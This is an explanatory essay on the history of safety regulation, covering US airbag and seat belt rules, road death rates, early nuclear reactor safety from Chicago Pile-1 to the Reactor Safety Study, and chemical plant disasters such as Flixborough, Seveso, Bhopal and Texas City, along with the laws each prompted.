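Belts work only if people wear them, and in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven did. An airbag needs no action from the driver. When a sensor detects a crash, the bag inflates within a few hundredths of a second, lengthening the driver's stopping distance and spreading the force. In July 1969, federal officials proposed requiring inflatable restraints, but airbags did not become mandatory in all new cars until September 1997.

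The first delays came from the courts and Congress. Manufacturers sued, and in 1972 a federal appeals court held that the government could require automatic protection but had not specified its test dummy precisely enough. As a stopgap, regulators allowed cars that would not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated these cars, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring them and gave itself the power to veto any later rule on automatic protection.

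Successive administrations then reversed each other. William Coleman, President Gerald Ford's transportation secretary, shelved the requirement in 1976. His successor, Brock Adams, revived it in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. Insurers challenged the cancellation, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled it arbitrary, partly because officials had not considered simply requiring airbags. The Court counted roughly sixty rule-making notices by then.

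In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, President Ronald Reagan's transportation secretary, required manufacturers to phase in automatic protection, either airbags or automatic seat belts, unless states with two thirds of the population passed suitable belt laws by 1989. This gave manufacturers a reason to lobby for belt laws. Many states passed them, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the rule remained in force. In 1991 Congress required airbags in every new car and light truck by the end of the decade.

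Seat belt laws saved more lives than airbags did. Charles Kahane's 2015 report for NHTSA, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, describes the belt laws of the 1980s as the only abrupt improvement in vehicle safety since 1960, because millions of people began using the belts already in their cars. Kahane estimates that in 2012 belts saved 15,485 lives and frontal airbags saved 2,930.

Opponents of the airbag were right about some of its dangers. Early airbags inflated hard enough to protect an unbelted adult, and they killed some children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes. Engineers had recognised this danger in the laboratory, but General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags in the 1970s, so there was little experience on the road. The delay had therefore postponed learning about the airbag's faults as well as its benefits. Manufacturers introduced less forceful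 airbags from 1998.

A separate fault appeared years later, when some airbag inflators made by Takata began to burst and throw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that the recall covered more than 63 million airbags. More than five years after the 2015 recall order, nearly 16 million had still not been replaced.

### Death rates and lives saved

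American road deaths rose for most of the twentieth century, but deaths per mile fell.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | about 31,200 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | about 32,900 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | about 33,200 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | about 36,400 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | about 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | about 51,100 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | about 41,900 | 1.5 |
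| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The rate fell by almost four fifths between 1921 and 1960, before any federal standards for the whole car. Better roads, brakes and traffic control probably helped, as did drivers' growing experience. The rate then rose in the years before the 1966 Acts. From 1966 to 2025 it fell by four fifths, halving about every 25 years.

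The lowest full-year fatality rate is still that of 2014, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The rate rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic and then fell. The latest figure, from NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled for the first half of 2026, with an estimated 16,750 deaths, though full-year rates tend to be higher than first-half rates.

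To estimate how much of the long decline came from vehicles, Kahane worked backwards from actual deaths. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in frontal crashes with other vehicles, in cars with airbags and energy-absorbing steering columns. NHTSA's evaluations found that airbags cut the risk to belted drivers in such crashes by 25.3 percent, so without airbags 510 drivers would have died. Belts cut the risk by 42 percent, so without belts either, 879 would have died. If the cars had also had rigid steering columns, 1,000 would have died. In this example, the three technologies together saved 619 lives.

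Kahane applied this method to the national records and estimated that vehicle technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. The figure includes lives saved by technology that manufacturers fitted before any standard required it, and by campaigns and laws that increased seat belt use. NHTSA later put the lives saved from 1968 to 2019 at more than 860,000, according to *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*.

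The occupant death rate per mile fell by 81 percent between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributes a 56 percent reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a further 57 percent to everything else, including roads, medicine, less drunk driving and a change in who drives. Together, these reductions leave about 19 percent of the original risk (0.44 × 0.43). The gains from vehicle technology came slowly. In 1975, seven years after the first standards, the average vehicle on the road was still less than 10 percent safer than in 1955, because so many old ones remained in use.

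NHTSA's *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that vehicle safety technology cost about $1 trillion from 1968 to 2019 and produced benefits worth $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion excluding the value people place on life and health for their own sake. It attributes 63 percent of the net benefit to federal requirements and the rest to technology that manufacturers fitted voluntarily.

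### Whether drivers offset the gains

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had not reduced road deaths at all. Drivers choose how much risk to take, trading safety for speed and convenience. If a crash becomes less likely to kill them, they may drive less carefully. A driver's risk is

$$R = p \times q$$

where $p$ is the chance of a crash and $q$ the chance of dying in one. If a safer car reduces $q$ by 20 percent, the driver's risk stays the same only if $p$ rises by 25 percent. Pedestrians would then be worse off, since they face more crashes and get no protection from the driver's belt.

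Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers. He then used it to project death rates to 1972. Actual death rates were no lower than projected. The rate for occupants was somewhat lower than the model predicted and the rate for pedestrians was higher, as the theory implied.

Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected that Peltzman's totals included deaths that car standards could not have prevented, such as those of motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing fast. In 1981 he compared cars built before and after the standards and estimated that the standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that drivers offset some of the benefit, but much less than all of it. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found fewer deaths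 among occupants under state seat belt laws and no significant increase among pedestrians and cyclists, although the laws saved fewer lives than NHTSA had expected.

Peltzman's data also ended too early to settle the question. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology prevented only about 5 percent of potential occupant deaths in 1972, an effect that could easily go undetected in a model of national death rates. Later data are harder to reconcile with full offsetting. From 1983 to 2012 the risk due to the vehicle roughly halved, so drivers would have had to double the risk from everything else to cancel the gain. Instead, Kahane's index of that other risk fell from 51 to 43. Better roads and medicine may conceal some extra risk-taking, but probably not enough to have doubled the risk.

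Even partial offsetting would make NHTSA's estimate of lives saved too high. The estimate assumes that people would have driven the same way in less safe cars, when they might have driven more carefully.

### Sweden

Sweden improved much faster than the United States. About 1,300 people died on its roads in 1970 and about 220 in 2019, while traffic roughly doubled, so deaths per mile fell by about 90%. Over the same period, American deaths fell from more than 52,000 to about 36,000, and deaths per mile fell by 75%, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety*. Driving a mile was slightly more dangerous in Sweden than in the United States in 1970, but less than half as dangerous by 2019.

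Sweden and the United States had access to much the same vehicle technology. Volvo, a Swedish company, introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and American cars had shoulder belts by 1968. But Sweden required people in front seats to wear belts from 1975, almost ten years before New York passed the first such law in the United States. Sweden also set a stricter alcohol limit for drivers and made more use of speed cameras.

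In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the principle that no one should die or suffer serious injury on the roads. It makes the people who design and run the road system responsible for keeping crash forces low enough for people to survive. Where cars mix with pedestrians, for example, the recommended speed is 30 kilometres an hour (about 19 miles an hour). Engineers also put cable barriers down the middle of many rural roads, so fewer driver mistakes ended in head-on collisions, and deaths on those roads fell by about three quarters.

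American regulators were slower to protect people outside the car. In the late 1960s Haddon urged designers to remove sharp ridges from the fronts of cars, since many pedestrians were hit at survivable speeds. The European Union began requiring pedestrian-protection tests for new car designs in 2005. In 2024 NHTSA proposed its first standard for protecting pedestrians' heads from car bonnets.

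## Nuclear power before 1979

Nuclear engineers tried to make reactors safe before they had a serious accident to learn from. A large release of radioactivity might harm thousands of people, far more than a car or airliner crash, so regulators relied mainly on rules written in anticipation of accidents.

### Chicago Pile-1

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. It was a stack of graphite blocks with uranium set among them. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Rods coated with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held back the reaction until Fermi had them pulled out.

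The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) describes several layers of protection. One rod would drop in automatically if the reaction became too strong, and a physicist moved another by hand. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe, ready to cut a rope and release an emergency rod. Three men above the pile could flood it with a cadmium solution. Fermi had the last rod withdrawn in steps, predicting each time where the neutron count would level off. Shortly before noon, the automatic rod dropped in because someone had set its threshold too low, and Fermi paused the experiment for lunch.

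These precautions depended on the reaction growing slowly. Let $k$ be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and $\ell$ the average time between one fission and the next. When $k$ is slightly above 1, the power doubles in about

$$t = \frac{\ell \ln 2}{k-1}$$

Most neutrons in such a pile cause another fission within about a thousandth of a second. Fermi raised $k$ to about 1.0006, so with those neutrons alone the power would have doubled about every second. But fragments of split atoms release about 0.65 percent of the neutrons later, after some 13 seconds on average. These "delayed" neutrons raise the average $\ell$ to about 0.085 seconds and the doubling time to more than a minute and a half. If $k$ had risen above about 1.0065, the reaction could have grown without the delayed neutrons, much too fast for a man with an axe to stop it.

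Fermi stopped the reaction after less than half an hour, at a power of about half a watt. The National Park Service notes that the pile had no radiation shield or cooling system. At such low power, it would have needed them only if something went wrong.

Building the pile in Chicago still put the city at risk. According to the University of Chicago, the project had planned to build it west of the city, but construction there fell behind. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, did not ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an essay accompanying a book about the dangers of AI, argues that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, but that an unknown physical effect could have left part of Chicago uninhabitable. The risk was easier to accept during the war, when people feared that Germany would build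 an atomic bomb first.

### Planning for the worst credible accident

Civilian nuclear power in the United States began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* (2024). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate the new industry.

Its earliest protection was distance. In 1950 a committee of experts advising the AEC proposed keeping the public away from a reactor to a radius, in miles, of

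$$R = 0.01\sqrt{P}$$

where $P$ is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need an empty circle 17 miles in radius. Electricity companies wanted plants closer to their customers, so the AEC came to accept containment, a strong and nearly airtight building around the reactor, as a partial substitute for distance.

Engineers decided how strong the protection should be by using a design-basis accident, a severe but believable accident that the plant must withstand without harming the public. For most American reactors this was a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. Even after the chain reaction stops, the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, at first several percent of full power, so emergency pumps must replace the lost water or the fuel will melt.

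Defence in depth means having several protections, so that the failure of one does not cause a disaster. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and the containment surrounds the vessel. Important pumps and power supplies have spares. In 1957 Congress made the expert committee permanent and required it to review every application for a power reactor and publish its advice.

One weakness of the method was that engineers tended to assume a plant able to survive the largest pipe break could survive smaller ones. But a small leak may leave the pressure too high for some emergency pumps to work, and it develops slowly enough that operators have time to intervene and might make it worse.

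### WASH-740 and the liability cap

Before private companies would build reactors, they wanted to know who would pay for an accident. Congress asked for an estimate of the damage, and Brookhaven National Laboratory produced one, WASH-740, in 1957. It assumed that a reactor lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and containment both failed. The worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021). Experts put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody knew the figure.

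The Price-Anderson Act, passed that September, limited total liability for an accident to $560 million. Private insurers would cover $60 million, the most they would offer, and the government the other $500 million. The cap was 8 percent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

Supporters argued that the Act guaranteed victims some compensation and that the industry could not start without it. Critics objected that it moved the risk to the public and gave companies less reason to be careful. If the one-in-a-million estimate was right, the expected property damage from the worst case was only $7,000 per reactor each year. Insurers had almost no operating record to check that estimate against.

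A 1965 update estimated that the worst accident could kill perhaps 45,000 people, more than the earlier estimate because reactors had grown. One contractor could show only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year among a thousand reactors. Another method gave a much lower probability. Wellock points out that even its most pessimistic figure meant about one accident since the age of the dinosaurs. AEC staff considered both probability estimates useless, and the AEC did not release the update until 1973.

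### Windscale and SL-1

Britain had its first serious reactor accident a month after Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for bombs. Neutrons had knocked carbon atoms out of place in the reactors' graphite, which stored energy there. Operators periodically heated the graphite to release this energy. In October 1957 this procedure overheated one reactor and its uranium caught fire. The instruments were badly placed to detect the hottest spots, so staff took two days to discover the fire. They put it out by pumping in water and shutting off the air.

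After the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in England, officials banned milk from about 200 square miles of farmland because the milk contained radioactive iodine. Later estimates of the number of cancers the fire may have caused are in the low hundreds. The contamination could have been worse without the filters on top of the chimneys. The physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding them late in construction, and some colleagues had mocked them as a folly.

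The government closed both reactors for good. In 1959 Parliament required licences for commercial reactors, and a nuclear inspectorate followed. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the full accident report secret, and the public could not read it until 1988. Other organisations therefore had less chance to learn from it.

SL-1 was a small US Army reactor in the Idaho desert. On 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting its control rods when one of them lifted the central rod about 20 inches instead of the required four or so. The reaction could then grow without delayed neutrons, and in a few thousandths of a second the power rose to several thousand times its normal maximum. Water turned to steam, and the explosion threw the reactor vessel upwards and killed all three men. Nobody knows why the man lifted the rod so far, although SL-1's rods had often stuck before.

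SL-1 had no containment building, but it was far from any town. Designers learned from the accident that a reactor should stay shut down even with its most powerful control rod completely removed, so that one mistaken pull cannot start it. This was easy to apply to new designs, whereas nobody could change how Windscale's graphite behaved.

### When containment might fail

Until 1966, regulators had counted on containment to hold the radioactivity even if everything else failed. That year the AEC's advisers realised that the fuel in the largest new reactors might melt through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. Engineers joked that the fuel would keep going to China, and the problem became known as the China syndrome.

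Some advisers wanted stronger containment. General Electric (GE) wanted to make emergency cooling so reliable that the fuel would not melt. GE also argued that the design-basis accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. The AEC's Clifford Beck replied that reactors should have different kinds of protection, so that one weakness could not defeat them all. The AEC kept containment but softened the requirements for it and relied more on emergency cooling.

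Safety now depended on how often equipment would fail, and estimates differed enormously. GE estimated the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while AEC staff used one in a thousand. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called GE's estimate "nonsense". GE had underestimated the chance that a single fault would disable several shutdown devices at once, which had already happened at a reactor in West Germany.

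### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, to estimate the risk properly. Its leaders hoped the results would reassure the public and make people forget WASH-740. Before the work was finished, Congress split the AEC and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, in 1975. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power, combining the chances and consequences of many possible accidents.

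The method uses an event tree, which starts with a fault and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. In a hypothetical example, a reactor has a small leak once in 1,000 years, its emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and its containment fails one time in ten if the fuel melts.

| After the leak | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
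| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

The chance of a core melting is the sum of the last two rows, one in 100,000 per reactor-year. If large breaks happen once in 10,000 years and cooling is equally reliable after them, they add a tenth as much risk.

A fault tree estimates how often a system fails by tracing failures back to its parts. Suppose either of two pumps can cool the reactor and each fails independently one time in ten. Both then fail one time in 100. But if operators also mistakenly switch off both pumps one time in 50, cooling fails about three times in 100, and operators cause most of the failures. Adding a third pump would lower the rate only to about two in 100 if operators switched off all three just as often.

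Rasmussen's team applied these methods to two real plants, screening about 130,000 possible sequences of failures. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, fifty times the one-in-a-million figure that experts had long repeated. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the smallest class of leak contributed roughly seven times as much to the chance of a core melt as large pipe breaks did. Human error, testing and maintenance were important causes of failure in about half of the safety systems.

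The summary was more reassuring. It predicted that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that an accident at one of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. Critics objected to comparing these uncertain estimates with well-measured risks, such as those of air travel.

Reactors had not run long enough to show that core melts happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study counted almost 2,000 reactor-years, including those of military reactors, without an accident that affected the public. Being 95 percent confident of that limit would require about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, or 600 years of running 100 reactors.

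### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, seven months before the NRC published the final study, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and the flame ignited the foam seal. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables, disabling safety systems that were supposed to be independent. Some of those systems' cables ran closer together than the plant's own requirements allowed.

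Five and a half hours into the accident, operators at one reactor had lost control of all eleven valves used to lower its pressure, and only a small pump intended for another purpose was still adding water. Workers restored the valves in time. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, point out that people saved the reactor by improvising after human error had started the accident.

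In November 1980 the NRC issued binding fire rules that required plants to protect at least one set of the equipment needed for shutdown. Plants could separate it from its backup with a wall that could resist fire for three hours. They could also use a shorter-lasting barrier or 20 feet of clear space, if they added fire detectors and automatic extinguishers. The rules came more than five and a half years after the fire, and applying them to existing plants took much longer. In the early 1990s tests showed that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many plants had installed to comply, could fail well before its rated time.

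### The dispute over uncertainty

The Reactor Safety Study said that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study for the NRC, praised its method but found this range "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. Data were scarce, some of the statistics were wrong, and the treatment of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several systems, was unconvincing.

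Common causes matter because defence in depth relies on safety systems failing independently. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a chance of one in 100, its chance is one in a million. The first two failures will happen together about a hundred times for every accident, so engineers will have many near misses to learn from. A fire that disables all three systems at once removes this protection and can cause an accident without any near misses beforehand.

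The study's analysis of Browns Ferry produced a misleading probability because it treated the loss of the last four valves as a random event. It calculated a 63 percent chance that the loss would have happened earlier, but the valves had stopped because they ran out of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues compared this to concluding that a car which went 250 miles on one tank of petrol had a 15 percent chance of going 500 on the next.

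Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had probably overstated the risk by a factor of about 12. But it also found that the study's stated range of error was too narrow by a factor of 13. The study's defenders and critics therefore agreed that it had understated its uncertainty.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. Lewis and colleagues had also warned the NRC in September 1978 that its research and regulation did not reflect the study's findings about small leaks and human error. Regulators still concentrated on large pipe breaks and gave much less attention to whether operators could recognise an ordinary equipment fault from their instruments. On 28 March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not realise that a valve was stuck, and part of the reactor's core melted.

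## Chemical plants since Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal

In the early 1970s, a company that wanted to run a nuclear reactor had to show regulators that the reactor could withstand the worst accident they thought credible. Companies that handled large amounts of flammable or poisonous chemicals faced no comparable test in Britain, Italy or India. The accidents at Flixborough in 1974, Seveso in 1976 and Bhopal in 1984 changed this, and they led to many of today's rules for hazardous plants.

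### Flixborough, 1974

The Nypro works near the English village of Flixborough made the raw material for a kind of nylon. From 1972, as part of the process, the works blew air through cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, as it flowed downhill through six large reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155°C, far above its normal boiling point, and only the pressure in the reactors kept it liquid. If it escaped, much of it would turn to vapour at once.

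On 27 March 1974 workers found the fifth reactor leaking through a crack about six feet long. Managers met the next morning and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart the plant. The official inquiry's report, *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), found that only one person at the meeting seriously worried about restarting without knowing why the reactor had cracked. Nobody thought the pipe was more than a routine plumbing job. The works engineer had left early that year, and no one else on site had both the training and the authority to object.

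The sixth reactor stood lower than the fourth, so workers welded three lengths of pipe into a dog-leg. At each end of the pipe was a set of bellows, a flexible steel sleeve that allows for expansion. The pressure pushed against each end with a force of about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two pushes would have lined up and cancelled. In the dog-leg they tried to turn the pipe, which put a sideways force on each set of bellows of

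$$F = T \times \frac{d}{D}$$

where $T$ is the 38-tonne push, $d$ the difference in height between the two ends and $D$ the distance between the bellows. Since $d$ was about a fourteenth of $D$, the sideways force was about 2.8 tonnes, and manufacturers do not design bellows to take any.

Nobody at Nypro did this calculation or consulted the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned clearly against this kind of arrangement. The only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Workers tested the assembly for leaks at 9 kilograms per square centimetre, although the plant's safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11.

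The pipe lasted two months. On Saturday 1 June, the pressure and temperature rose higher than any it had been exposed to before, though not high enough to open the safety valves. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, notes that a shortage of nitrogen would have discouraged operators from venting gas to lower the pressure. The pipe gave way and a huge cloud of vapour escaped. The cloud reached a fired heater and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tonnes of TNT, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*.

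The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, which stood close to the reactors. It also damaged 1,821 houses. The toll could have been much worse, but the works stood among fields and had far fewer people on site than on a weekday.

The Flixborough inquiry heard 173 witnesses and reported in April 1975, ten months after the explosion. Some experts argued that a smaller pipe nearby had burst first. The inquiry rejected this theory because it depended on too many unlikely events happening in a row.

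The Flixborough inquiry's main recommendation was that companies should design, build and test every modification to the same standard as the original plant. This became the practice called management of change, in which qualified people review and approve an alteration before anyone makes it. At Flixborough, a form requiring the name of whoever had calculated the load on the bellows would probably have stopped the job. Companies have continued to have accidents after changes that nobody had properly reviewed, although the inquiry thought such a combination of errors "very unlikely ever to be repeated" and may have been right about the exact combination.

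Britain's main safety law of this period, the Health and Safety at Work Act, followed a 1972 committee report and was already before Parliament when the Flixborough plant exploded, so it was not a response to the accident. It became law on 31 July 1974.

The explosion did lead the government to set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which began work in January 1975. One problem was that officials did not know what companies were storing. Nypro had about 434,000 gallons of dangerous liquids on site but licences for only 8,500. In 1976 the committee proposed requiring companies to tell the regulator about large stocks of hazardous substances, and regulations requiring this followed in 1982.

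### Seveso, 1976

The ICMESA plant at Meda, north of Milan, belonged to the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche and made trichlorophenol, an ingredient in disinfectants and herbicides. Early on Saturday 10 July 1976, workers stopped a batch before it was finished, switched off the stirrer and left for the weekend. The liquid was at about 158°C, well below the temperature at which chemists expected a runaway reaction.

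But the steam that had heated the reactor had made the upper part of its wall much hotter than the liquid. With the stirrer off, the wall overheated a thin layer at the liquid's surface, where a slow reaction began and produced more heat. More than six hours later the pressure burst a safety disc. The vent led straight into the open air, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over the neighbouring town of Seveso. Dioxin is an extremely poisonous compound that forms when trichlorophenol production gets too hot. Many estimates put the amount released at around one or a few kilograms.

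The company told local officials the next day that a herbicide cloud had escaped, and residents were warned not to eat fruit and vegetables from their gardens. Over the following days, leaves withered, animals died, and children developed sores. The company's laboratories soon found dioxin in samples, but the authorities did not learn this until about ten days after the release. The first families left their homes on 26 July, sixteen days after the release, and more than 700 people eventually had to leave.

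Nobody died immediately. About 200 people, mostly children, developed chloracne, a severe skin disease, and officials had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered to keep dioxin out of food. Later studies found more cases of some cancers than expected, but no clear increase in cancer deaths overall.

Before Seveso, reactors making trichlorophenol had overheated and released dioxin in Ludwigshafen in 1953, Amsterdam in 1963 and the English town of Bolsover in 1968. Chemists therefore knew that the process could run away, but not that a runaway could start from a temperature as low as the one at Seveso.

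The European Community adopted its first directive on major accident hazards in June 1982, and member states had until January 1984 to apply it. Operators of the most hazardous sites had to tell the authorities which dangerous substances they held, how a major accident could happen and how they would prevent it, in a document that became known as a safety report. Operators also had to write an emergency plan for the site, while the authorities wrote one for the surrounding area. People living nearby had to be told what to do in an accident. Governments had to report major accidents to the European Commission, so that companies in one country could learn from a failure in another.

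The Community tightened the directive in 1987 after Bhopal and in 1988 after a warehouse fire near Basel, where water from the fire hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine. The 1996 revision, Seveso II, added controls on building homes near hazardous sites. Crowded housing had raised the death tolls at Bhopal and in a 1984 gas explosion outside Mexico City that killed about 500 people. Seveso II also required companies to have a safety management system, because investigators had traced many accidents to poor management.

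In 2003 the European Union widened the directive after a cyanide spill in Romania, an explosion at a Dutch fireworks depot and another at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse. The EU revised the directive again in 2012, less because of accidents than because it had changed its system for classifying chemicals and needed to update the directive's lists. This revision, Seveso III, also strengthened inspections and the public's access to information.

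### Bhopal, 1984

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary used methyl isocyanate (MIC) to make pesticides in Bhopal, a city of several hundred thousand people. MIC is a liquid that boils at 39°C, and its vapour attacks the lungs and eyes. On the night of 2 December 1984, one tank held about 41 tonnes of it.

Several hundred kilograms of water got into the tank. Water and MIC react and give off heat, and the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises. The tank's safety valve opened, and most of the contents escaped over the next two hours or so. The gas was heavier than air and spread through the crowded settlements beside the plant while people slept. The plant had four protections against such a release:

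| Protection | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction would be slow | Off since June |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | On standby, and too small for so large a release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Disconnected, because workers had removed a corroded pipe |
| Water jets | Absorb gas in the air | Could not reach the top of the vent |

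The Bhopal plant nominally had defence in depth, but its protections did not fail independently. The plant was losing money, and managers had cut staff and maintenance while large amounts of methyl isocyanate (MIC) remained on site.

The number of deaths at Bhopal is still disputed. The state government counted 3,787 people killed by the gas, and Indian authorities later awarded compensation for more than 5,000 deaths. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the following years. Hurried mass burials and cremations made an accurate count impossible, and doctors often could not tell whether a later death was caused by the gas. More than half a million people received compensation for injuries.

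The source of the water is also in dispute. Many investigators think workers were washing out pipes nearby and water leaked through valves into the tank because nobody had inserted the metal disc that should have sealed off the tank. Consultants for Union Carbide argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had deliberately connected a hose to the tank. In either case, working protections should have made the release much smaller.

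Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who had been a safety adviser at the British company ICI, thought the plant's large stock of MIC mattered more than the argument over the water. MIC was an intermediate, a chemical made in one step of the process and used in a later one, so the plant could have made it as needed and stored very little. Kletz had been urging companies since Flixborough to reduce their stocks of dangerous chemicals, and his slogan was "what you don't have can't leak". Some manufacturers soon cut their stocks of MIC. But the owner of a former Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, gave up MIC only in 2011, after a fatal explosion there in 2008 had thrown debris near an MIC tank.

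### The laws that followed Bhopal

India passed its Environment (Protection) Act in 1986. In 1987 it amended its factory law to make companies tell workers and neighbours about hazards, and in 1989 it issued rules on notification, safety reports and emergency plans much like Europe's. Union Carbide paid $470 million in a 1989 settlement with the Indian government, but a court did not convict seven former managers of causing death by negligence until 2010.

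Union Carbide assured the public that its plant in Institute, West Virginia, was safe. In August 1985 a leak of another chemical at the plant sent more than 100 people to hospital. The next year Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. It required companies to tell local officials which hazardous chemicals they held, and local committees to plan for accidents. It also required many factories to publish their yearly releases of toxic chemicals.

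None of this required a company to run its plant more safely. Congress addressed this in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, a year after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. The law told the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, to write a rule to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write one to protect people outside the plant. It also created the Chemical Safety Board to investigate accidents. Like the NTSB in transport, the Board makes recommendations but cannot issue rules.

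OSHA's rule requires companies to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process, maintain the equipment, train the operators and investigate incidents. It also made management of change a legal duty. Before altering a process, a company must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and how long the change will last. The only exception is replacing a part with an equivalent one, so the rule would have covered the Flixborough pipe.

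EPA's rule also requires companies to analyse the worst accident that could affect the public and to send the agency a summary of their safety programme. Congress set a November 1993 deadline for the first version. According to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the agency published it in June 1996, and companies then had three years to comply.

| Accident | Response | Time after the accident |
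|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, June 1974 | UK notification rules, 1982 | 8 years |
| Seveso, July 1976 | European directive, June 1982 | 6 years |
| Bhopal, December 1984 | India's Environment (Protection) Act, May 1986 | 1½ years |
| Bhopal | US right-to-know Act, October 1986 | just under 2 years |
| Bhopal | OSHA's process safety rule, February 1992 | 7 years |
| Bhopal | EPA's risk management rule, June 1996 | 11½ years |
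| Bhopal | Chemical Safety Board begins work, 1998 | 13 years |

Congress reorganised American aviation just over two years after the Grand Canyon collision. Of the chemical safety laws, only the Indian Act and the US right-to-know Act came sooner after an accident.

### Texas City and West

OSHA's rule had been in force for almost thirteen years when BP's refinery in Texas City exploded on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for about three hours without letting any out. A gauge designed to measure only the bottom of the tower showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into an old disposal system whose chimney opened straight into the air. Vapour from the liquid exploded and killed 15 contractors in and around temporary offices nearby.

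The Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that the same disposal system had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. BP had a management-of-change procedure for placing temporary offices, but people moved in before the review was complete. The Board also found that in the ten years before the explosion OSHA had carried out no planned comprehensive process safety inspections at any refinery.

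An independent panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, for evidence that its processes were safe. Preventing such injuries does not necessarily make a refinery less likely to explode.

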